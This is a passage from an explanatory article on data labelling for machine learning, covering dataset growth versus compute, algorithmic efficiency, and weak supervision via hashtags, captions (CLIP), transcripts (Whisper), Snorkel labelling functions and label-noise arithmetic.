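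Such forecasts can be badly wrong about the ceiling. For one method of choosing skin pictures to label, the ceiling estimated from the pilot was 54.7%, but the model reached 68.7% once all the pictures had labels. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argues for this reason that researchers should judge a curve by how well it predicts results on larger datasets rather than by how closely it fits existing results.

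### Where the curves fail

The formulas use the number of labels, but near-copies of a picture add little information. Ten camera-trap frames of the same badger provide ten labels but little more variety than one frame. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) removed the 20% of ImageNet pictures that were most typical of their group, many of them nearly identical, and lost no accuracy.

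If the training and test sets share copies of the same pictures, a network can score well by memorising them. Sun and colleagues found that 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures had a near-copy in JFT-300M. When they removed them from the test, accuracy went from 79.2% to 79.3%, so memorised copies do not explain the gain from JFT-300M.

A curve can also fail when the test pictures differ from the training pictures. In the camera-trap experiments of Beery and colleagues, training on four times as many pictures from the same sites barely helped at new sites. *Broken neural scaling laws* notes that performance on unfamiliar data is often harder to predict and may not improve steadily as the training set grows. A small amount of relevant data can then help more than a large amount of other data. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025)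 took two models already trained on hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays and trained them further on X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. For some tasks at the clinic, further training on 30,000 local X-rays was enough to outperform the original models.

Both formulas assume that the examples are a random sample, but selected examples can give better results. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that if a project could rank its examples perfectly by difficulty and keep the right ones, the error could fall exponentially instead of as a power law. They also fine-tuned a pretrained network on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 and matched the result from the whole dataset. In *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026), a network trained to outline organs in medical scans did better with a selected 20% of the annotations than with a random 40%.

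Selecting examples works best when the dataset is large. Sorscher and colleagues found that it is better to keep the hard examples from a large dataset but the easy ones from a small dataset, because a network needs them to learn the basics. Their ranking methods also made rare classes rarer unless the researchers corrected for it. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports that methods of this kind fail when they keep about 30% of the data or less. That limit may not have applied to the CIFAR-10 network because it was pretrained.

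Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, found the same pattern in results from language models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On the AIME, an American school contest, a model trained on 1,000 selected solutions got 56.7% of answers right, compared with 53.3% for one trained on 59,000 and 50.2% for one trained on 114,000. On the hardest questions, a model trained on 1,000 solutions got 28.4% right and one trained on a million got 64.9%. The training sets came from different projects, so they differed in more than size. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that a few hard examples can improve a skill the model already has, but that it needs many more to learn a new one.

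These savings do not always reduce the cost of annotation. The 1,000 solutions came from a pool of 59,000 that already had answers. Most of the ranking methods that Sorscher and colleagues tested need a label for every picture before they can discard any, so they save computing time but no labelling. The method they used to drop 20% of ImageNet needs no labels, so a project could use it to choose its pictures before paying anyone to label them.

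## Have labelled datasets stopped growing?

Open collections of hand-labelled images have barely grown since ImageNet, but collections with automatic labels have grown more than a thousandfold, and companies keep most of those private. The common claim that labelled datasets stopped growing after 2012 is therefore roughly true of the first kind but not the second, and the researchers who made it were counting different things.

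### Who made the claim, and about which datasets

In 2017, Sun and colleagues called it surprising that the largest dataset had stayed the same size for five years while GPUs got faster and networks got deeper. A 101-layer ResNet was still trained on the same million or so images as the eight-layer AlexNet. They attributed the stalled growth mainly to the lack of human-verified datasets larger than ImageNet.

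Taken literally, the claim was already false. The paper's own experiments used JFT-300M, which has 300 million pictures, and Google researchers had described an earlier version of it in 2015. Even the full ImageNet has 11 times as many pictures as ImageNet-1k, the subset used in the contest. Most researchers, however, were still training on the same dataset.

In *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) claimed more narrowly that new open labelled vision datasets had stayed roughly the same size since ImageNet and AlexNet. All seven authors worked for Scale AI, a company that sells labelling, and they call human annotations "indispensable" in their subtitle. The company gains if readers decide that more labels are needed, but dataset sizes are easy to check. The four largest open image collections on their list are Open Images (9 million pictures), Tencent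 ML-Images (17.5 million), YFCC-100M (99.2 million) and PlaNet (126 million).

Open Images and Tencent ML-Images are about the size of the full ImageNet, which has 14.2 million pictures. YFCC-100M and PlaNet are seven to nine times as large. The claim that labelled datasets have stopped growing holds only if "labelled" excludes information that came with the photographs, such as the uploader's tags or the location.

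The third source is a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that the datasets used to train vision models doubled in size every 41.5 months, and those used to train language models every 15.8 months. That is about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year for vision and 0.2 for language, so vision datasets were growing, but slowly. Villalobos and colleagues add that the vision trend had not held in the previous four years, when a few models used far more pictures than before, up to 3 billion.

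### What Epoch counted

Epoch's figures describe the data that well-known models used, not all the datasets that existed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as notable if it improved on the best result for a recognised benchmark, has over 1,000 citations, mattered historically or was in wide use. For each model, Epoch records the number of unique examples in its training data. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* gives the example of a model trained on 100 bird photos, which has a training set of 100 however often it goes through them.

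The unit used to measure dataset size depends on the task. Epoch's guide, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, uses pictures for image classification, words for language models and speech recognition, and picture-caption pairs for captioning. One captioning model trained on 82,783 COCO pictures with five captions each, so its dataset counts as 413,915 examples.

Counting by model lowers the trend whenever a new model reuses an old dataset. The guide lists 60,000 examples for a 2012 network by Cireşan's group, because it was trained on the old MNIST digits, and 1.28 million for a 2015 ResNet. Neither number measures the size of the largest dataset available in that model's year.

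The count also doesn't separate labelled from unlabelled data. ImageNet's labelled pictures are data points, and so are the words in the 40 gigabytes of unlabelled web text that OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2. The faster growth for language is therefore hardly evidence about labels. Villalobos and colleagues chose to study unlabelled data, and say in a footnote that labelled data could still be the bottleneck because it is harder to get.

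### The datasets themselves

The table lists some of the best-known labelled datasets since 2009. A hashtag or caption counts here as a label, although a weak one.

| Year | Dataset | Examples | Kind of label | Who or what made the labels | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | ImageNet | 14.2 million pictures by 2014 | Class name | Crowd workers | Yes |
| 2014 | COCO | 328,000 pictures | Class names, 2.5 million masks | Crowd workers | Yes |
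| 2015 | Deep Speech 2, English (Baidu) | 11,940 hours of speech | Transcript | Mostly people | Partly |
| 2016 | YFCC-100M | 99.2 million pictures | Tags and captions | The people who uploaded them | Yes |
| 2017 | JFT-300M (Google) | 300 million pictures | Class name | An algorithm | No |
| 2018 | Instagram (Facebook) | 3.5 billion pictures | Hashtag | Instagram users | No |
| 2018 | Open Images V4 | 9 million pictures | Class names, some boxes | Models, with people checking | Yes |
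| 2019 | Tencent ML-Images | 17.5 million pictures | Class names | Older datasets, extended automatically | Yes |
| 2021 | JFT-3B (Google) | Nearly 3 billion pictures | Class name | A partly automatic process | No |
| 2021 | ALIGN (Google) | 1.6 billion pictures | Caption | Web pages | No |
| 2023 | SA-1B (Meta) | 11 million pictures | 1.1 billion masks | A model, for nearly all of them | Yes, for research |
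| 2025 | Google's web pairs | 100 billion pictures | Text from the same page | Web pages | No |
| 2026 | ReImageNet | 50,000 pictures | Class names and boxes | Seven trained annotators | Yes |

Among the open picture collections in the table, only ImageNet, COCO and ReImageNet have hand labels throughout, and ImageNet is by far the largest. People wrote the tags and captions in YFCC-100M for their own purposes when they uploaded the pictures, so these are weak labels. SA-1B and Open Images are not much smaller than ImageNet, but a model drew nearly all of SA-1B's masks, and models proposed the labels in Open Images, with people checking only some of them. Tencent ML-Images is bigger than ImageNet because it combines pictures from ImageNet and Open Images. Growth has therefore paused since about 2010 for general-purpose picture collections that are both open and hand-labelled.

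Datasets with automatic labels kept growing. Google's collection of images paired with text from the web has 100 billion pictures, 7,000 times as many as ImageNet's 14.2 million. That increase took 16 years, a rate of 0.24 orders of magnitude a year, which is more than twice what Epoch found for vision models. The comparison overstates the growth in labelled data, because text on the same page as a picture may have little to do with it.

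Companies rarely publish the size of their private hand-labelled collections, so it is harder to tell whether these have grown. Emam and colleagues describe how the carmaker Tesla collects pictures and video from its customers' cars and has people label a selection of them. The supply never runs out and labelling all of it would cost too much, so software chooses the examples likely to be most informative.

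The number of pictures in a dataset also doesn't measure the labour that went into it. Checking ImageNet's candidates took an estimated 133,000 hours. COCO has only 2% as many pictures as ImageNet but took 85,000 hours, because its workers outlined every object. After ImageNet, some of the money went into more detailed labels rather than more pictures, which looks like a collapse on a chart of dataset sizes.

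### How fast computing power and algorithms grew

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010 for notable models. Its November 2026 update, *Trends in AI*, gives a factor of 5 a year since 2020 for the largest language models.

These rates depend on which models are included. An OpenAI analysis from 2018, based on about 15 models, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used over 120 models and put the doubling time closer to six months. Over ten years, compute would grow about 40 billion-fold at the first rate and a million-fold at the second.

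Algorithms have improved too, so a given result now takes less compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of networks on ImageNet and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed one forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute, so the compute required halved every 16 months. Over the seven years between the two networks, Moore's law, the traditional rate of improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement.

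The factor of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training stops. AlexNet went through the pictures 90 times but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62, and stopping then would have reduced the factor to 30.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to the published results of 124 models instead of retraining them. They found that better algorithms halve the compute needed on ImageNet every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over ten years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 28 if the halving time were 25 months, and by a factor of about a billion if it were 4 months.

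They also show why an easy target like AlexNet's makes progress look slow. By their formula, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy and 0.7 months for 88%, because an old network might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%.

The table extends each rate over ten years.

| What grew | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per vision model, 2022 count | 1.22 times | 7 times |
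| Words per language model, 2022 count | 1.69 times | 190 times |
| Words per language model, newer Epoch count | 3.7 times | 480,000 times |
| Training compute, notable models | 4.4 times | 2.7 million times |
| Algorithmic efficiency, AlexNet's accuracy | 1.68 times | 180 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency, ImageNet models | 2.5 times | 10,000 times |

Even rounded up to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the first rate gives only tenfold growth in a decade, far less than 2.7 million-fold. The slow growth is also harder to measure. Epoch considers its most reliable records accurate to within a factor of three and its least reliable to within a factor of 30. Errors of that size hardly affect a million-fold trend, but a few could distort a tenfold one.

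Newer estimates of algorithmic progress mostly concern language models, and they vary even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found efficiency improving 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its author's best guess was about 10-fold. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still found that existing estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

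Some of this progress may really be growth in compute or data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold. They attribute most of the rest to replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, with transformers, the kind behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so the saving grows with the size of the run. Their estimate for the largest runs extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested.

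They attribute a smaller part of the gain to balancing network size better against the amount of training text, which in practice meant using more text. The Epoch review goes further and suggests that most of the measured progress in software may come from better training data. If so, the separate rows for data and algorithms partly count the same thing, and a count of examples doesn't capture improvements in their quality.

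### Why the gap doesn't prove that labels are the limit

The 2.7-million-fold growth in compute covers every kind of notable model, including language models that learn mainly from unlabelled text, while the tenfold growth in data is for vision alone. The ratio between them, 270,000, is therefore not a like-for-like comparison of compute and data growth.

Data also doesn't need to grow as fast as compute. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. If the best use of a bigger budget is to increase both equally, each grows with the square root of compute. Villalobos and colleagues use this rule, which comes from experiments with language models, but warn that it is less certain for pictures. Under this rule, a 2.7 million-fold increase in compute requires about 1,600 times as much data (√2,700,000), so tenfold growth in data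 falls short by a factor of 160. Networks can also go through the same pictures many times, as AlexNet did, so extra compute is useful even without extra examples.

What matters is how much accuracy more data would have bought. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an estimate:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C rises with compute and D rises with the number of training pictures, and both also rise with the year, to allow for better algorithms. Each σ lies between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either input limits accuracy however much there is of the other. With 2012 algorithms,

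D = 1.78 + 0.063 × ln(pictures ÷ 1.28 million)

For ImageNet-1k the logarithm is zero, and σ(1.78) is 0.86. AlexNet's compute gives a σ(C) of 0.71, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to what AlexNet achieved. Compute was the tighter limit in 2012, since unlimited compute would have raised the predicted accuracy to 86% and unlimited pictures only to 71%.

With 3 billion pictures, D rises to 2.27 and the ceiling from 86% to 91%. By this estimate, staying with ImageNet-1k lowered the best networks' accuracy by about five percentage points, and only once they had enough compute to approach the ceiling. The figures are rough, since the uncertainty in the 1.78 alone puts the lower ceiling between 77% and 91%. But networks later reached similar accuracies, about 87% without extra pictures and 90.45% for the network that Google pretrained on JFT-3B. This agreement isn't an independent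 test of the formula, because Erdil and Besiroglu fitted it to results of this kind.

They also divided the credit for past progress among algorithms, compute and data. Each share depends on the order in which the three enter the formula, so they averaged the shares over every order. ViT-e in the table is a large Google network from 2022.

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
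| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | None added |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error fell by 23.7 percentage points with no extra labels. Extra data accounts for a quarter of the later progress, but the added pictures were labelled automatically, so this share isn't evidence that people needed to write more labels.

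Better algorithms did little to reduce the number of labels needed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that they increased the effective size of a dataset by 38% a year, but the confidence interval runs from −47% to 134%, so the effect could be zero. Hernandez and Brown describe part of their 44-fold saving in computation as data efficiency, because EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet after 22 times fewer passes through the pictures. But each of its roughly four passes still used all 1.28 million labelled pictures, so needing fewer passes saved electricity but no annotators' time.

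### Why did open hand-labelled datasets stop growing?

Emam and colleagues blame cost. A collection ten times the size of ImageNet, made in the same way, would take about 1.3 million hours of checking, or $13 million at $10 an hour. Few university groups could raise that, and Li couldn't get federal grants even for the original. Compute has also become cheaper more steadily than labels have. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. The four-click method let annotators draw boxes several times faster, but they can't repeat that gain every year.

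Cost is a weaker explanation for the slow growth of labelled datasets at large companies, which had the money but mostly spent it on compute. Spending on large training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, according to Epoch AI, and the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a labelling budget had grown at that rate for ten years, with a fixed price per label, it would have bought about 6,300 times as many labels.

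Cost also does not explain why most papers used the contest subset of ImageNet when the full labelled dataset was available for research throughout the supposed pause.

Shared benchmarks explain that better. If two teams train on the same pictures, the difference in their scores comes from their methods. A team that adds ten million pictures may get a better score, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from its method. Communications of the ACM's *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* describes a study in which Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and two colleagues analysed five years of papers on a website that links machine-learning papers to their datasets. Only eight datasets, including ImageNet, appeared more than 500 times each, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers.

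Researchers have released thousands of datasets despite the habit of sharing benchmarks, but that habit made a new dataset unlikely to reward its creators. This may be the best evidence for a related explanation, that academics get too little credit for data work. The other evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as ImageNet getting a poster instead of a talk in 2009 and a mentor warning Li against the project. But ImageNet made its creators famous, and according to Communications of the ACM, dataset makers now like to advertise their work as "the ImageNet of" some other field. The rewards seem to go to very few datasets, which would discourage anyone considering spending three years on another.

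Outsiders can't use JFT or the Instagram pictures because private companies own them. Anyone can look at public Instagram posts, but researchers may not copy them in bulk to build their own dataset. Publishing pictures of people has also become riskier. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS Celeb, a collection of pictures of 100,000 people, after the Financial Times found that the people it contacted had not given permission. Researchers kept using the pictures, and almost six months later a conference workshop still relied on a smaller version. The ImageNet team kept its dataset available but blurred the faces of people in the background. A company that already owns billions of pictures has little reason to take on these problems to help its competitors.

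Ownership can't be the whole explanation, because the largest private collections aren't labelled by hand either. Diminishing returns from more data are part of the reason, especially for the networks of the early 2010s. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which object detection stopped improving as the training set approached 100 million Flickr pictures. They suspect that AlexNet and the other networks in that experiment were too small to benefit, and that the Flickr labels were noisier than Google's. A few years later, larger networks made bigger datasets worthwhile, but by then companies had found ways to label them automatically.

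JFT-300M shows how little some of those companies valued human checking. At one second per label, checking all 375 million labels would take one person 104,000 hours and cost about $1 million at $10 an hour. About 20% of the labels were wrong, so each error found would cost 1.4 cents. One second is optimistic with 18,291 classes, and collecting three votes on every label would triple the cost, but Google could easily have paid either amount. Sun and colleagues instead trained on the noisy labels and got better results than with ImageNet.

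## Can labels be taken from text and tags that already exist?

People attach words to pictures and recordings for their own reasons, such as to help others find a post or to subtitle a film. Weak supervision uses these words as training labels. It works well for subjects that people often write about, and a large enough dataset can make up for wrong labels if the errors are random.

### Hashtags

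In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures, without anyone checking these labels by hand. They chose a list of hashtags and downloaded pictures that had at least one of them. They then merged hashtags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and discarded any that were not on the list. If a picture had two hashtags left, the network's target was a probability of 0.5 for each.

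After this pretraining, they fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet-1k. The largest reached 85.4% top-1 accuracy, a record at the time, compared with 79.8% without the Instagram pictures. Fine-tuning used all 1.28 million of ImageNet's hand labels, so the hashtags supplemented those labels rather than replacing them.

The record came from only 940 million pictures, whose roughly 1,500 hashtags matched the names of ImageNet-1k's classes. The full 3.5 billion pictures had a broader list of 17,000 hashtags. To compare the two sets, Mahajan and colleagues pretrained a network of the same size on each, froze it, and trained only a new final layer on ImageNet. The matched hashtags gave 83.3% accuracy and the broader list gave 83.6%, so matching nearly made up for not having almost four times as many pictures. The matched list did worse when the target classes were more varied, scoring about 7 points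 below the broader list on a test with 9,000 ImageNet classes.

Some hashtags make better labels than others. Pictures tagged #eiffeltower look much alike, while #party could go with almost any picture, and the networks predicted concrete hashtags more accurately. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) adds that tags such as #repost may have nothing to do with the picture, and that users leave much of what is visible untagged. Hashtags also don't show where things are in a picture. A network pretrained on hashtags was slightly worse at locating points on people's bodies than one pretrained on ImageNet, scoring 65.3 instead of 67.0.

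### Captions

A network trained on hashtags can name only the classes on its list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) avoided this limit in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* by using whole captions. Their model, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The 100 million Flickr pictures in YFCC-100M would not have been enough, because only about 15 million had a title or description in ordinary English. Many of the others had a file name as their title.

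The team first trained a model to predict each caption word for word, which is difficult because a photograph could have many different captions. They then gave the model an easier task, matching each photograph in a group to its caption. Together with a simpler way of representing the text, this made learning about 12 times as efficient.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The score s(i, j) for picture i and text j is the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, multiplied by a scale that the model learns. For a batch of N pairs, the scores give two sets of probabilities:

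p(text i | picture i) = e^s(i, i) ÷ Σⱼ e^s(i, j)

p(picture i | text i) = e^s(i, i) ÷ Σⱼ e^s(j, i)

The contrastive loss averages the cross-entropy loss over both:

loss = −(1 ÷ 2N) × Σᵢ [log p(text i | picture i) + log p(picture i | text i)]

Suppose that a batch of three pairs produces these scores, with the correct pairs on the diagonal:

| | "A fox crossing a road" | "A badger at night" | "An owl on a fence" |
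|---|---|---|---|
| Fox photograph | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Badger photograph | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Owl photograph | 0 | 1 | 3 |

For the fox photograph, the probability of the correct caption is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e¹), or 0.84, which gives a loss of 0.17. The owl photograph has the same loss. The badger photograph scores higher with the fox caption than with its own, so the correct caption has a probability of only 0.26 and the loss is 1.35. The average loss over the three rows is 0.56.

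Down the columns, the probabilities of matching each caption to its own photograph are 0.72, 0.42 and 0.84. These give losses of 0.33, 0.86 and 0.17, which average 0.45. The loss for the batch is 0.51, the mean of the two averages. Training adjusts both networks to raise the scores on the diagonal and lower the others. If the badger pair's score rose from 2 to 4, the loss would fall to 0.22.

Each image's own caption serves as the right answer and the other captions in the batch as wrong ones, so nobody has to write a label. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which made the task much harder than choosing among three. Some of the captions treated as wrong must also have fitted the image, since a batch that large could easily include several pictures of foxes.

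### Turning class names into a classifier

To classify pictures with CLIP, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a fox". The text network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and CLIP predicts the class whose sentence scores highest with the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled pictures of the classes. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million hand-labelled pictures. An earlier zero-shot system had reached 11.5%.

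The wording used to describe each class affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for crane birds and crane machines, and the word "crane" alone cannot distinguish them. Using a sentence instead of the class name alone raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. But a developer still needs some labelled pictures to find out which wording works best.

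Radford and colleagues also estimated how many labelled pictures it took to match CLIP's zero-shot results, which used class names instead. They trained classifiers on the numbers from CLIP's image network, using a few labelled pictures per class. ImageNet needed 16 per class, or 16,000 labels in total. The median across their datasets was 5.4 per class, but one dataset needed 184. For flower species and one set of satellite pictures, a single labelled picture per class worked better than the class names.

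### Transcripts

Speech recognition has an equivalent source of labels in recordings that people have already transcribed. For *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. An earlier project combined seven existing speech datasets to get 5,140 hours. Transcribing takes at least as long as listening, so paying people $10 an hour to transcribe Whisper's audio would have cost at least $6.8 million.

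Many online transcripts are the output of speech recognition software, and the team didn't want Whisper to copy that software's mistakes. They removed transcripts with signs of machine output, such as text all in capitals or without commas. Whisper was often competitive with earlier supervised systems on standard tests, without fine-tuning on those tests' training data. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, still calls Whisper the most prominent example of weak supervision in speech.

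### Rules that vote

Sometimes the text contains clues to a label but not the label itself. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that lets experts write rules for using such clues. Each rule is a short program, called a labelling function, that takes an example and returns either a suggested label or no label.

One of their tasks was to find news sentences that mention a married couple. Suppose an expert writes three functions for it. The keyword function looks for words such as "wife" near the two names, the database function looks the pair up in a list of known couples, and the surname function checks whether their last names match.

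Snorkel has no correct answers to test the functions against, so it estimates their accuracy from how often they agree. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a direct formula for three functions. For each function, let a be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a coin toss has a = 0 and a perfect function has a = 1. If two functions make mistakes independently, then

a₁ × a₂ = 2 × (share of examples on which they agree) − 1

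Suppose that the keyword and database functions agree on 77% of sentences, keyword and surname on 68%, and database and surname on 62%. The three products are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24, which is enough to solve for each a:

a(keyword) = √(0.54 × 0.36 ÷ 0.24) = 0.9

The keyword function is therefore right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the database function and 70% for the surname function.

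These accuracies determine how much each vote counts. The odds of being right are 19:1 for the keyword function, 4:1 for the database function and 7:3 for the surname function. Suppose the keyword function votes "yes" and the other two vote "no". A majority vote gives "no", but if couples and non-couples are equally common, the odds of "yes" are 19 ÷ (4 × 7/3), or about 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. Snorkel trains the final network on such probabilities, so doubtful labels have less influence. When all three functions vote, the weighted vote is right 95% of the time and the majority vote 92.1%.

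The final network can also learn clues that the functions miss. In a task about the side effects of chemicals, it correctly linked magnesium to a muscle disease in a sentence that none of the 33 functions had labelled.

The calculation gives wrong accuracy estimates when functions make the same mistakes. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten functions. Five always vote the same way and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent will estimate the first five to be 100% accurate, because they always agree, and the other five to be 50% accurate. Snorkel therefore looks for functions whose votes are too closely related and adjusts for that relationship.

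The team tested the system at a workshop for biomedical researchers, 14 of whom had seven hours to learn it and write functions for the married-couples task. The team compared their results with those of networks trained on seven hours of crowd workers' labels, or about 2,500 labels at 10 seconds each. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed couples and false alarms, the researchers averaged 30.4, compared with 20.9 for the hand labels. Individual researchers scored from 12.0 to 48.7, and only eight of the 14 matched or beat the hand labels. Training on the full hand-labelled dataset raised the score to 54.2, the same as Snorkel's developers got with 11 functions of their own.

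### How quantity outweighs random errors

Suppose that a task has two possible labels and chance flips a fraction ε of them. A model disagrees with a label when the model is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that a model with true error R therefore disagrees with this share of the labels:

ε + (1 − 2ε) × R

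If 20% of labels are flipped, the predictions of a model with a true error of 10% differ from 26% of the labels, and those of a model with a true error of 20% differ from 32%. The better model's lead therefore shrinks from 10 points to 6. Random variation in a measured percentage falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a lead 0.6 times as large takes about 2.8 times as many examples (1 ÷ 0.6²). For any fraction ε of flipped labels below one half, the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)².

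| Labels flipped | Examples needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) gives a guarantee with the same factor, crediting it to Angluin and Laird. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that even a quantum computer could not avoid this factor in the worst case.

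The formula also weakens the case for collecting repeated votes on training examples. If workers are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. By the formula, matching one perfect label takes 1.6 of these majority labels, or 4.8 votes, but only 2.8 single votes on different examples. A project with plenty of unlabelled examples should therefore spend its training budget on labelling new examples once each, though its test labels still need repeated votes.

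Networks can learn from far noisier labels than these. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled digits to MNIST for every correctly labelled one. Only 11% of the labels were then correct, compared with 10% by chance, but a network trained on them still classified over 90% of the test digits correctly.

That tolerance depended on having enough data. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed 10,000. Including the random labels, the training set grew 23-fold, from 22,000 examples to 510,000. The square rule predicts a similar increase of 21.5-fold, or (51 ÷ 11)², because the share of deliberately correct labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51.

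Mahajan and colleagues ran a similar test on a billion Instagram pictures. Replacing 10% of the hashtags with random ones lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two points.

### Errors that do not average out

These results depend on the errors being unrelated to what is in the picture. Suppose 20% of the pictures labelled "violin" show violas, and every viola in the dataset has this label. A model that can tell the two instruments apart is marked wrong on every viola, so a model that calls every viola a violin fits the labels better, and more examples only make this more certain. In the formula, ε is 100% for violas, so 1 − 2ε is −1 and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

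The correct label therefore needs to be the most common one for each kind of picture. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks coped well with errors that favoured particular classes, as long as the correct label was still slightly more common than any wrong one. Accuracy fell when the most common wrong label became as frequent as the correct one.

Whisper learned an error of this kind. Many online transcripts include the speaker's name, which a listener can rarely work out from the audio, so early versions of the model output plausible but invented names. The team fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without names. Training on more transcripts like the original ones would have reinforced the error.

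Captions are also systematically incomplete. In one set of 500 photographs, a caption mentioned on average only 2.7 of the 8 main objects, according to *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015). *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that people routinely leave some types of information out of captions because they see no need to mention them, and that models trained on captions reason poorly about the same things. This may be one reason CLIP was bad at counting objects. Annotators given different instructions did include the missing information, but that means paying people to write captions.

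### Weak supervision in 2025 and 2026

Training on captions has become a standard way to build image models. *LR0.FM* (2025) lists successors to CLIP trained on up to 10 billion image-text pairs. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports 79.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for a network smaller than the best CLIP model.

Developers also use caption-trained networks as the part of a language model that processes pictures. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares many of them in this role. With one large network from Meta, the combined model scored 88.8 on a test of whether an object is in the picture, but only 13.6 on questions about charts. This may be because captions seldom state the numbers in a chart, though low image resolution may also have hurt the score.

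Evidence on labelling functions is more mixed. An earlier paper argued that 50 hand labels were as good as a set of functions on many standard tests, but *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that those tests were too easy. On four of six older text tasks, fewer than 200 hand labels matched the functions, but sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types took more than 1,000. On a task about unfair contract terms, adding functions written by a law student to 200 hand labels raised the F1 score from 35 to 58.

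They also found that a simple majority vote did about as well as weighting each function by its estimated accuracy. In the Snorkel experiments, this weighting had added 0.5 to 5.5 points over an unweighted average. Writing good functions may therefore matter more than weighting them well.

The functions can now be built from the output of AI agents instead of hand-written rules. *SALUS* (2026) does this to find wrong answers in a test of database queries. Its functions based on different kinds of evidence had an average correlation of only 0.08, which suits a method that relies on independent mistakes.

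### Pictures without words

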